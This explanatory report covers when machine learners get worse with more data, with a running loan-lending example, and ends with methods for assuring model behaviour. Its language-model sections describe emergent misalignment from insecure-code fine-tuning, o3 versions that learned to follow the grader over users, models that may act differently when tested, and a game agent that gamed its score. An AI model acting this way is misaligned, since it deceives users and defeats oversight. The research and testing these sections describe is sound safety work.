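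Loog and Viering identify two conditions essential for dipping, and this learner meets both. First, no model available to it fits the problem, because some repayers owe much less than the defaulters and others owe much more, so a single cut-off cannot separate the two groups. Second, the learner optimises a different measure from the lender's. It chooses averages that are close to the training examples, whereas the lender counts wrong decisions. A learner that minimised wrong decisions directly would choose a cut-off that approved everyone with no debts.

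Such mismatches are common because most learners minimise a convenient substitute for the error rate, which is hard to minimise directly. Loog and Viering cite an artificial problem on which every linear classifier that uses a common type of substitute is wrong almost every time.

They also suggest that dipping can explain *negative transfer*, in which data from one setting harm performance in another. If a lender added a million foreign loans to its 9,000 domestic ones, its model would fit foreign borrowers well. Even if the model's error rate on domestic loans rose, the learner would have done what its training objective required.

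### Learners that minimise the right loss

Training the learner on the same loss that the lender uses to judge it is a natural remedy for dipping, but it does not guarantee a monotone curve. Loog and colleagues proved this for *empirical risk minimisation*, the common method of choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data.

In one example, the input is 0.1 in 99,999 cases out of 100,000 and 1 in the remaining case. The correct output is always 1. The learner fits a straight line through the origin, so it only has to choose a slope. Both training and testing use the squared error.

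A slope of 10 fits the common cases exactly but predicts 10 for the rare one, which gives a squared error of 81. If a small training set includes the rare case, that case pulls the slope down towards 1, and the model becomes badly wrong about nearly every case. The table shows how the average risk changes.

| Training examples | Chance of including a rare case | Squared error on common cases if one is included | Average risk × 100,000 |
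|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.81 | 81.8 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.68 | 87.8 |
| 99 | 0.1% | 0.21 | 101.4 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.007 | 87.6 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.00008 | 81.7 |

At first, the chance of including a rare case grows faster than the harm from including one shrinks, so the risk rises by about a quarter. After about 99 examples, the common cases outweigh the rare one quickly enough for the risk to fall again. Loog and colleagues turn this into a general test. Let Lₙ be the loss on a common case after training on one rare case and n − 1 common ones. If the learner makes no error on common cases when it trains only on them, and the rare case is rare enough, the curve rises from n to n + 1 whenever

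(n + 1)Lₙ₊₁ > nLₙ

In other words, the harm from one unusual example has to shrink at least as fast as 1/n.

Using this test, they proved that linear models without an intercept can fail under the squared loss, the absolute loss and the hinge loss, which support vector machines use. Estimating the variance of a bell curve can fail too. In all four settings, for any training set size, one more example makes the learner worse on average for some population, which rules out even the looser version of the rule.

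However, the theorem allows the population to be different for each sample size. It shows that having 9,000 records does not guarantee protection, but not that the curve for any particular lender will rise. The populations in the proofs also have only two kinds of case, one of them extremely rare. Real loan data include rare and extreme borrowers too, but a model with many features and thousands of ordinary records may be much less sensitive to them.

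Loog and colleagues also calculated some curves that they could not analyse in general. Adding an intercept did not remove the problem. With the absolute loss, one curve zigzagged up and down, and later work showed that it does so forever. In another case, the ordinary learner was monotone, but adding a small penalty on large weights made its curve rise. The same kind of penalty can remove peaking, but a developer cannot assume that it always improves a learner's curve.

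These results are consistent with learning theory, which guarantees that many learners approach the best available model as their data grow. The guarantees only set upper limits on a learner's excess error over that model. If the limit is 10 percentage points with 9,000 records and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, it will be about 7 points with 18,000. The actual excess could rise from 2 points to 3 without breaking either limit.

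Learners that work without correct answers can fail in the same way. *k-means clustering* sorts data into k groups, for example types of customer, by choosing k centres that minimise the average squared distance from each example to its nearest centre. Loog, Krijthe and Bicego (2023) showed in *Also for k-means* that more data can make the method worse. For every training set size from 14 upwards, there is a population on which adding one more example raises the expected loss when k is two. This never happens when k is one.

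For 14 examples, that population has three values. One case in 784 is at −1, and the rest are split equally between 0 and 1/7. If the training data include both common values but not the rare one, the learner puts its centres on the common values, and the average loss is 1/784. If the data include a rare case, one centre moves to −1 and the other has to cover both common groups, which raises the average loss to at least about 1/196, four times as much. Adding a fifteenth example makes it more likely that the data include a rare case. The proof assumes that the software finds the best possible centres, but practical versions often find only approximate ones, so their curves could look different.

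*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) contrasts machine learning with a principle that W. Ashby proposed for living things, "never lose what has been gained". In the paper's general model of learning, a curve can rise only if the learner forgets or its circumstances change. The learners above keep all their data, and their populations stay the same. But they fit a new model each time, so nothing requires them to preserve what the previous model got right. The paper treats the minimum conditions for a rising curve as an open problem.

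### The fair coin and correct models

It is tempting to blame all of this on models that do not match reality. The coin example, which Loog and Viering credit to Grünwald and Kotłowski (2011), in *Bounds on Individual Risk for Log-loss Predictors*, shows that a correct model is not enough. As described earlier, a learner with a uniform *prior*, to which every chance of heads is equally likely, gets worse at first on a fair coin. After h heads in n flips, it predicts heads with probability

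(h + 1) / (n + 2)

This formula explains why its average penalty, or log loss, is still as high as 0.765 after two flips. The two flips are equally likely to match or differ. If they differ, it predicts 1/2 and its loss is 0.693. If they match, it predicts the same result again with probability 3/4, and its loss is 0.837. The average loss then starts to fall, reaching 0.764 after three flips and about 0.698 after 100.

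The learner's model is correct in the usual technical sense, because a fair coin is among the possibilities it considers. The learner's predictions get worse only because its first one was already perfect for this coin. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, seeing one flip lowers the expected loss from 0.693 to 0.530. Seeing one flip raises the expected loss only if the chance of heads is between about 29% and 71%.

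The flip helps on average across coins of every bias, and a similar result holds for Bayesian learners in general. If the prior matches how often each kind of problem occurs, more data never hurts on average across those problems, though it may hurt on any one of them. A lender works in one market, and a good average across all the markets it might have entered doesn't rule out harm in that one. The lender also rarely knows whether its prior is right.

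Some learners improve more reliably with extra data when their model is correct. In 2019 Loog and colleagues left open whether more data always helps, or at least never hurts, on average when estimating the variance of a bell curve from data that really follow one. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* shows that this is true, with proofs found by versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. If the mean is known, the expected excess log loss is infinite with one or two examples, 0.82 with three, 0.36 with four and 0.07 with ten. Each extra example also helps less than the one before, as most people expect.

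Unlike the coin learner, this method has no prior that could happen to be perfect before any data arrive. The result also extends to many variables at once, but the loss becomes finite only when there are slightly more examples than variables. The proof assumes that the data follow a bell curve, and Loog and colleagues had already shown that the same method can get worse with more data from other populations. A lender could therefore rely on the proof only after checking that its own data follow a bell curve.

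### How common are the failures?

The Learning Curves Database (LCDB 1.0), released in 2022, was the first large attempt to measure these problems. It covered 20 learners and reported 246 datasets, though a later count found curves for only 196. LCDB 1.0 concluded that most curves were largely well behaved, but it compared only neighbouring training set sizes, which can miss a slow rise over a longer range.

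*LCDB 1.1*, whose creators include two of the same researchers, covers 28 learners and 265 datasets. It measures each curve at four times as many training set sizes, starting with 16, 18, 20 and 21 examples, and trains each learner 25 times at each size on different splits of the data. This took about 600,000 hours of processor time.

The researchers test a curve by finding the two sizes between which the average error rises most, then checking whether chance could explain the rise. Picking the largest of many differences makes false alarms likely, so they divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of pairs of sizes. A curve that ran up to 9,000 examples would have 74 sizes and 2,701 pairs, which would lower the threshold to about 0.002%. The test therefore probably misses many small violations.

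By this standard, 10.4% of the curves rose somewhere, and 11.1% did on the 72 most carefully selected datasets. The same test flagged only 5.1% of the curves in LCDB 1.0, barely above the 5% that chance could produce in the worst case. A curve also counts as ill-behaved in the database if it is not *convex*, that is, if improvement speeds up at some point instead of slowing down. Such a curve may still be monotone. The table gives the share of curves with either problem for some of the learners.

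| Learner | How it works | Ill-behaved curves |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Asks a series of questions | 1.5% |
| Gradient boosting | Adds small trees that correct earlier errors | 1.9% |
| Random forest | Combines many trees | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | Turns a weighted sum into a probability | 5.3% |
| Ridge classifier | Fits a weighted sum, with a penalty on large weights | 17.0% |
| Multilayer perceptron | Trains a small neural network | 27.9% |
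| Linear discriminant analysis | Treats each class as a bell curve of the same shape | 37.7% |
| Sigmoid support vector machine | Separates classes after an S-shaped transformation | 58.1% |

Some of these results match the theory. Linear discriminant analysis, for example, tends to peak when the number of examples is close to the number of features. Most of the sigmoid support vector machine's violations look like dipping, but nobody had known that this learner could produce ill-behaved curves, and the cause is still unclear. A curve that appears to dip may also recover with more examples than the dataset contains.

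The neural network's peaks have a more mundane cause, which is that the software trains on small batches and the last batch gets whatever examples are left over. With batches of 200 and a training set of 401, the last batch contains just one example, which can disrupt training. The peaks disappeared when the features were rescaled to have similar averages and spreads. It is still fair to count this quirk against the learner, because a lender that added one record to a training set of 400 would get a worse model.

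Across all the learners, the most effective form of rescaling reduced the share of rising curves only from 10.4% to 9.5%. One form nearly eliminated the problem for the ridge classifier, but another did not, and rescaling made nearest centroid worse.

Violations also make a learner's progress harder to predict. Standard formulas fitted to the curves had a typical squared error more than ten times as large for curves that rose as for monotone ones. A lender that used such a formula to decide whether to buy more records could badly misjudge their value.

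These results show that learners can get worse with more data outside artificial settings. They do not show that the problem is common among the learners a lender would probably choose. Trees and combinations of trees are popular for tables of data, and their rates are low enough to be due to chance, but combinations of trees dipped severely on one dataset about endgames in a Chinese board game. *LCDB 1.1* also used each learner's default settings, and careful tuning might prevent some violations. Its test checks whether a rise is real, not whether it is large enough to matter. Its datasets are also much smaller than those used to train modern language models.

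A sensible lender would therefore treat a rising curve as a real but moderate risk that depends heavily on which learner it chooses. It can plot its own curve by training on random subsets of its records, which takes little computation for a loan model. There are also ways to modify a learner so that its expected error does not rise as data is added.

### Language models and unexpected conduct

People expect good conduct from a language model as well as a low error rate. If a company trains a model to write code, for example, people expect its answers about history or medicine to remain honest. A learning curve for coding errors would not show whether those answers had become dishonest.

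The best-known example is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues named it in a 2025 paper, *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code and not mentioning the flaws. Then they asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as harmful advice or claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

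The researchers also trained a model on similar insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone cannot explain the effect. The first model seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant quietly harming its user. The researchers had selected the eight questions, so 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Stronger models have also since replaced GPT-4o.

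In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries out responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they and its users want, but it might instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. These two outcomes are hard to tell apart when they lead to the same behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, published in July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

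Comparing versions from the same run is a good way to study the effect of more training, because they share a starting point and a method. But another run might have gone differently, so a claim about the learner would need several runs. The beliefs were also artificial, and safety training might have changed the result.

These failures differ from the ones on learning curves. When a loan learner peaks or dips, its expected risk rises on an agreed measure. The insecure-code model learned the task in its training data, but its behavior changed on questions outside that task. A reward-seeking model may keep scoring better while becoming less likely to do what its users want. Reinforcement learning also gives a model more practice, rather than more examples from a fixed population.

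Dipping is the closest parallel to reward-seeking, since in both cases training optimises a substitute for what people care about. This is only an analogy, and Loog and Viering, who wrote their survey before either experiment, do not draw it. They do expect more complicated kinds of learning to fail in new ways. A proof that a learner's error rate never rises would not rule out emergent misalignment or reward-seeking, because neither has to raise the error rate on the training task.

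Suppose a lender fine-tunes a language model on 6,000 old letters to customers, some of which concealed fees. Plotting error rates against the number of letters might show that the model steadily gets better at matching the house style. But to find out whether it had learned to deceive customers more generally, the lender would have to ask it about subjects the letters never mentioned.

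## Methods for assuring a learner's behaviour

The simplest way to stop retraining from making a loan model worse is to keep the old model until a new one does better on fresh data. Other methods build an expectation into a learner, attach a reliable error rate to its predictions, or prove that a finished model meets a specification. Each method guarantees something different, and none covers everything people expect of a learner.

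### Switching only to better models

Viering, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Making Learners (More) Monotone*, present three *wrappers*, programs that run an existing learner and decide which of its models to use. The most cautious one needs a learner, regular batches of new records and a significance level α. For the lender, it would work like this:

1. Each month, the lender sets aside some of the new records and trains a new model on all the others, old and new.
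2. It runs the current model and the new one on the records it set aside, and counts the cases in which only one of them is right.
3. It switches to the new model only if a lead that large would occur by chance with a probability of α or less.
4. It adds the set-aside records to the training data for the following month.

Suppose the lender sets aside 1,000 loans, and the new model corrects 30 of the current model's errors but makes 20 new ones. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and the new model would lead by 30 to 20 or more about 10% of the time. With α at 5%, the lender keeps the current model, even though the new one made ten fewer errors. A lead of 32 to 18 or more would occur about 3% of the time, so with that result the lender would switch.

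The chance of switching to a worse model is at most α each month. Over n months, the lender therefore avoids every such switch with a probability of at least

(1 − α)ⁿ

With α at 5%, this is only 54% over a year. To raise it to 95%, the lender would need an α of about 0.4%, which would also make it slower to adopt better models. If it sets aside too few records, it may never switch. With four records, even a 4–0 lead would happen by luck one time in 16, which is more than 5%.

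Viering and colleagues also tested a simple wrapper that switches whenever the new model does at least as well on the set-aside records, and one that uses cross-validation, in which each of five models is tested on the fifth of the data it was not trained on. They ran a linear classifier on artificial problems that cause peaking and dipping, and on images of handwritten digits. The table gives averages over 100 runs. An update counts as harmful if it raised the error rate at all.

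| Method | Harmful updates: peaking | Harmful updates: dipping | Harmful updates: digits | Average error: peaking | Average error: dipping | Average error: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 31% | 50% | 27% | 19.8% | 49% | 42% |
| Simple wrapper | 23% | 37% | 12% | 19.5% | 45% | 40% |
| Significance test | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | 38% | 41% |
| Cross-validation | 34% | 19% | 28% | 20.8% | 28% | 41% |
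| Tuned penalty on large weights | 43% | 50% | 45% | 14.7% | 49% | 35% |

The significance test almost eliminated harmful updates (the zeros are rounded) and raised the average error by only one point on the peaking problem. But a tuned penalty gave much lower error rates on two of the three problems, despite many small setbacks. A lender that cares mainly about accuracy should therefore tune its learner before adding a wrapper.

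A learner can prevent most harmful updates and still not be monotone, because monotonicity is defined by average risk. If 5% of lenders switch to a model whose error rate is 10 percentage points higher and the rest keep their current one, the average error rate rises by half a point. In the experiments, the average curve for the significance test still seemed to rise in places, while the one for cross-validation seemed not to.

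### Comparing models without held-out data

Setting records aside is expensive for a lender that has few of them. Mhammedi (2020), in *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning*, gives a wrapper that uses every record for both training and comparison. It trains a model on the first k records, for each k in turn, and replaces the current model only if

average loss of the new model ≤ average loss of the current model − ξₖ

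Both averages cover the same k records. The required lead ξₖ allows for the possibility that the new model looks better only because it has fitted those records too closely. This lead is larger for learners whose models can move far from a starting point fixed in advance, and generally shrinks as records accumulate.

With a probability that the user chooses, such as 95%, the risk never rises once the learner has a modest number of records. The method works for any loss between 0 and 1. Its guarantee about average risk is slightly weaker than full monotonicity, because it allows a small rise with each record:

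R̄ₜ ≤ R̄ₜ₋₁ + 1/tᵇ

The user chooses b, which must be at least 1. Between 9,000 and 18,000 records, the permitted rises total 69 percentage points if b is 1, which makes the guarantee worthless, but less than 0.01 points if b is 2. A larger b also raises the lead a new model needs. Mhammedi originally claimed full monotonicity on average, but withdrew the claim after Olivier Bousquet and his collaborators found a mistake in the proof.

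The main drawback is computation, since 9,000 records could require training 9,000 models. The lender can reduce this by starting the comparisons later, but then has no guarantee for smaller training sets. The wrapper can also be less accurate than the original learner. The proof shows only that its excess risk over the best available model is at most three times the original learner's, plus a term that shrinks with more data. Mhammedi did not test how much accuracy is lost in practice.

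### A monotone version of every classifier

In 1996 Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi conjectured that no monotone learner could also approach the lowest possible error rate on every population. *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error* (Pestov, 2021) disproved this for yes-or-no predictions. *Monotone Learning* (Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues, 2022) then proved more generally that a wrapper can make any learner monotone, provided the learner sorts cases into a fixed number of classes.

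It follows that every *PAC-learnable* set of models has a monotone learner. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A set of models is PAC-learnable if some learner, given enough data, will probably return a model almost as good as the best in the set, whatever the population. More exactly, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there is a number of examples that guarantees

risk of the returned model ≤ lowest risk in the set + ε

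with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a finite set of H models, 2 ln(2H/δ)/ε² examples are enough. If the lender chooses among a million rule lists and sets both ε and δ to 0.05, it needs about 14,000 records.

*Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* (Li, Zhang and Li, 2025) describes PAC learning as monotone, but its proof covers only an upper bound on the risk, and the risk itself can still rise.

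Bousquet and colleagues' wrapper divides the data into blocks, each four times as large as the one before, except the last, which is the same size as the one before it. At each stage, it trains a candidate model on the earlier blocks and compares it with the current model on the next block. Any such comparison has a small chance of picking the worse model, which would raise the average risk.

The wrapper compensates by adding noise. For a yes-or-no decision, it pairs the chosen model with a copy that reverses every decision. One of the two is right in each case, so picking between them at random gives an average error rate of exactly 50%. The wrapper normally uses the final block to pick the better one, but it picks at random with probability 1/(2√n), where n is the size of that block. When n grows from 1,024 to 4,096, this probability falls by 1/128, from 1/64 to 1/128. That is just enough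 to offset the chance of switching to a worse model, which is also at most 1/128.

For a lender with 9,000 records, the result would be almost unusable. The wrapper would train its last candidate on only 341 records, use another 2,048 for comparisons, and leave the other 6,611 unused until the lender had 9,557 records in total. It would switch to that candidate only if the candidate's error rate were about 17 percentage points lower than the current model's. The lender would also have about a 1 in 128 chance of receiving a model with every decision reversed.

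The theorem still matters because it shows that a monotone learner can eventually reach good accuracy. These constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a better design might waste far less data. Bousquet and colleagues leave open whether a monotone learner can match the fastest possible rate of learning, which their learner falls short of by a logarithmic factor.

They also leave open whether the result extends to other losses, including those used in *regression* (predicting a number). Their proof requires that exactly one of a model and its opposite is right, and a prediction of how many pounds someone will repay has no such opposite. Mhammedi's wrapper covers predictions of the share of a loan that someone will repay, since the squared error then lies between 0 and 1, but it does not cover losses without an upper limit.

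*On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* proves monotonicity for standard linear regression when the data follow bell curves, even if the learner must also estimate the noise in the outcomes. Finding a regression method that is monotone for every population, with no limit on the loss, still seems to be an open problem in late 2026.

### Constraints on individual features

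A lender can also build a *monotonicity constraint* into its learner so that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. The learner can still perform worse when trained on more data.

Suppose the lender estimates repayment rates for three income bands, with 500 past borrowers in each:

| Income | Observed repayment rate | Score without constraint | Score with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
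| £20,000–£30,000 | 78% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| £30,000–£40,000 | 86% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| £40,000–£50,000 | 82% | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The constrained learner uses the best-fitting scores that do not fall as income rises. The top two bands are in the wrong order, so it merges them and uses their average. The 4-point difference between them could easily be due to chance, in which case the constraint may make the model more accurate. Learners that build many decision trees can apply the same constraint by rejecting any split that would give people with higher incomes a lower score.

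The guarantee holds for every applicant and every future model, but only if the constraint covers every feature that depends on income. A pay rise also lowers the ratio of debt to income, so if the model uses that ratio, the score could fall unless the lender constrains the ratio too.

Constraints reduce accuracy when the true pattern breaks them. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) presents a way to measure this loss in models that predict loan defaults, using five public credit datasets and three popular tree-based programs. It compares models with and without constraints on the same data, and deliberately reverses some constraints to test the effect of a developer getting the direction wrong. A lender could run the same comparison on its own records. This would be especially useful for a constraint on debt, because debt does not always count against an applicant.

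The choice of loss can also guarantee how a learner responds to new data. As described earlier, training a language model with a very small weight on a choice of answer A over answer B does not reduce A's lead. Bareilles and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of such choices if the loss is *strongly convex*, meaning it curves upwards in every direction from a single lowest point. The proof adds the choices gradually and shows that A's lead never falls. The loss of a large neural network is generally not convex, so this stronger guarantee does not cover ordinary training of language models.

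### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, which gives a set of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate, works with any finished model but needs a separate group of calibration examples with known outcomes. To miss the right answer no more than 10% of the time, a lender with 99 calibration loans would do the following:

1. It runs the model on each calibration loan and records 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model gave a 70% chance of repayment and the borrower repaid, the score is 0.3.
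2. It sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and uses the 90th as the cut-off.
3. For a new applicant, it calculates the score that each outcome would have, and includes every outcome whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.7. If the model gives an applicant an 80% chance of repaying, "repay" scores 0.2 and "default" scores 0.8, so the set contains only "repay". If it gives another applicant a 60% chance, the scores are 0.4 and 0.6, and the set contains both outcomes. The lender could refer that applicant to its staff.

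The 90th score is the right cut-off because the new applicant brings the number of scores to 100. If the applicant comes from the same population as the calibration loans, their score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, with n calibration examples and an error target α, the cut-off is the score with rank

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

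This argument does not require an accurate model. A poor model produces larger sets, and a lender that demanded 100% confidence would always get both outcomes. If retraining made the loan model worse, the guarantee would still hold after recalibration, but staff would probably have more cases to review.

The 90% figure is an average over possible calibration sets as well as applicants. With 99 calibration loans, the true rate for a particular calibration set typically differs from 90% by about 3 points. The rate can also vary between groups. If 90% of applicants belong to group A and the prediction sets include the true outcome for 93% of them, the overall rate is still 90% even if the figure for group B is only 63%. The lender can calibrate each group separately if it has enough data and knows each applicant's group.

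Overlapping groups make this harder. Angelopoulos (2026) extends a related method, conformal risk control, to a wider range of losses and uses it to reduce bias in predictions of reoffending across overlapping groups defined by race and sex. The guarantee is looser if the algorithm is unstable.

Distribution shift can invalidate the guarantee, because a new applicant's score is then no longer equally likely to have any rank. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* gives the example of a credit model built on data from mostly older, male cardholders and then used for younger applicants, more of whom are women. Calibrating on loans from before a recession would cause a similar problem, as would calibrating only on approved applicants, since the people a lender refused may behave differently. The lender needs recent outcomes to check whether its prediction sets are still right 90% of the time.

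### Proving that a model meets a specification

*Formal verification* uses mathematics to check whether a model has a given property for every input in a stated range, including inputs that no test has tried. The property must be defined precisely.

Suppose a tiny loan network measures income and debt in units of £10,000 and calculates

score = max(0, income − 2 × debt) − max(0, 1 − debt)

The lender wants to prove that everyone with an income of £40,000 to £50,000 and a debt of up to £10,000 scores at least 1.5. Over this range, the first term is at least 2 and the second is at most 1, so the score is at least 1. This bound is too low to prove the claim because it combines the worst case for the first term, a debt of £10,000, with the worst case for the second, no debt.

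The verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the range. For debts up to £5,000, the first term is at least 3 and the second at most 1, so the score is at least 2. For larger debts, the first term is at least 2 and the second at most 0.5, so the score is at least 1.5. Together, these bounds prove the property for every applicant in the range.

Larger networks can require an enormous number of splits. The small networks that researchers use to study ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, have 300 units that can each be on or off, giving up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, although good software can rule out most of them in groups. Later tools have verified image networks with millions of weights, but usually only for small changes to a single image. No comparable proof seems to exist for everything a large language model might write.

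In *No Trust without regulation!*, Terrier (2023) explains that verification suits systems such as ACAS Xu because engineers already have a mathematical definition of what the system should do. A simulator can also serve as the specification. In an industrial case, engineers verified a system that monitors anchor lines on offshore drilling platforms, proving its safe operating range and its stability under realistic disturbances. Terrier adds that engineers often optimise a network's code for the device that will run it, so they have to check that the optimised version still matches the one they verified.

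A proof covers one model, so the lender would need a new proof after each retraining. The lender could instead build verification into the learner, so that it releases only models that pass. This would guarantee the property for every model released, but the learner might sometimes fail to produce a new model.

Writing the specification is often the harder problem. "Approve creditworthy applicants" is too vague to verify, and if the lender could define creditworthiness exactly in terms of income and debt, it would not need to learn a model from data. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in medicine, where experts have never fully written down how they interpret scans. They also cite a UK driving rule against pulling out in a way that makes another driver slow down. To verify that a self-driving car obeys it, engineers have to assume how other drivers will behave, and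 the proof no longer applies if someone drives differently.

A precise specification can also be wrong. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* recounts an experiment in which researchers trained a system to get the highest score in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. A proof that it maximised its score would have shown that it met the specification, but not that it did what the researchers wanted.

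### Tests and monitoring for language models

Developers of language models often write a *behavioural specification*, a document that describes how a model should act, gives examples and sets priorities for when instructions conflict. For a model that writes to a lender's customers, it might include "state every fee in the contract" and "do not mislead customers". A program that has the contract can check the first instruction, but checking the second requires judgement, because a letter can mislead without containing a false sentence. The document guides training and testing, but most of it is too imprecise for a proof that the model complies.

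A *regression test* checks whether a new version can no longer do something the old one could. ("Regression" here means getting worse, not predicting a number.) The lender gives both versions the same requests, several times each because their answers vary, and scores the letters against the specification. The comparison resembles the one in a monotone wrapper, and the lender could apply the same significance test before switching versions.

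The overall score can rise even when a new version is seriously worse in some respect. Suppose the old version passes 1,960 of 2,000 tests and the new one passes 1,970. The new version fixes 30 failures, all of them about tone, but introduces 20 others, including 15 letters that leave out a fee. The lender should reject it despite the higher score. To catch such cases automatically, the lender can set a separate limit for each type of failure. The lender also needs tests on subjects outside the training data, to catch emergent misalignment.

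If a model passes all of 1,000 tests drawn at random from real requests, the lender can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, which could still mean up to about 300 faulty letters in every 100,000. The estimate becomes less reliable if customers start asking about other subjects, if the grader makes mistakes, or if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

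*Monitoring* extends the checks to letters that the model writes after release. A classifier can flag suspicious letters for staff to read, and the lender can return to the old version if the rate of problems rises. Suppose one letter in 1,000 is misleading, and the classifier flags 90% of misleading letters and 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 letters, it flags 90 misleading ones and 999 harmless ones, and misses 10 misleading ones. Staff therefore read about 12 flagged letters for each misleading one they find. They should also read a random sample of unflagged letters to estimate how many misleading ones the classifier misses.

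The lender can still prove a narrower claim about the whole system, that it never sends a letter with a missing or incorrect fee. An ordinary program could compare the fees in each letter with the customer's contract and block any letter with an error. Engineers could verify that program for every possible letter, whichever model wrote it. The proof would not rule out a misleading sentence about a correct fee.
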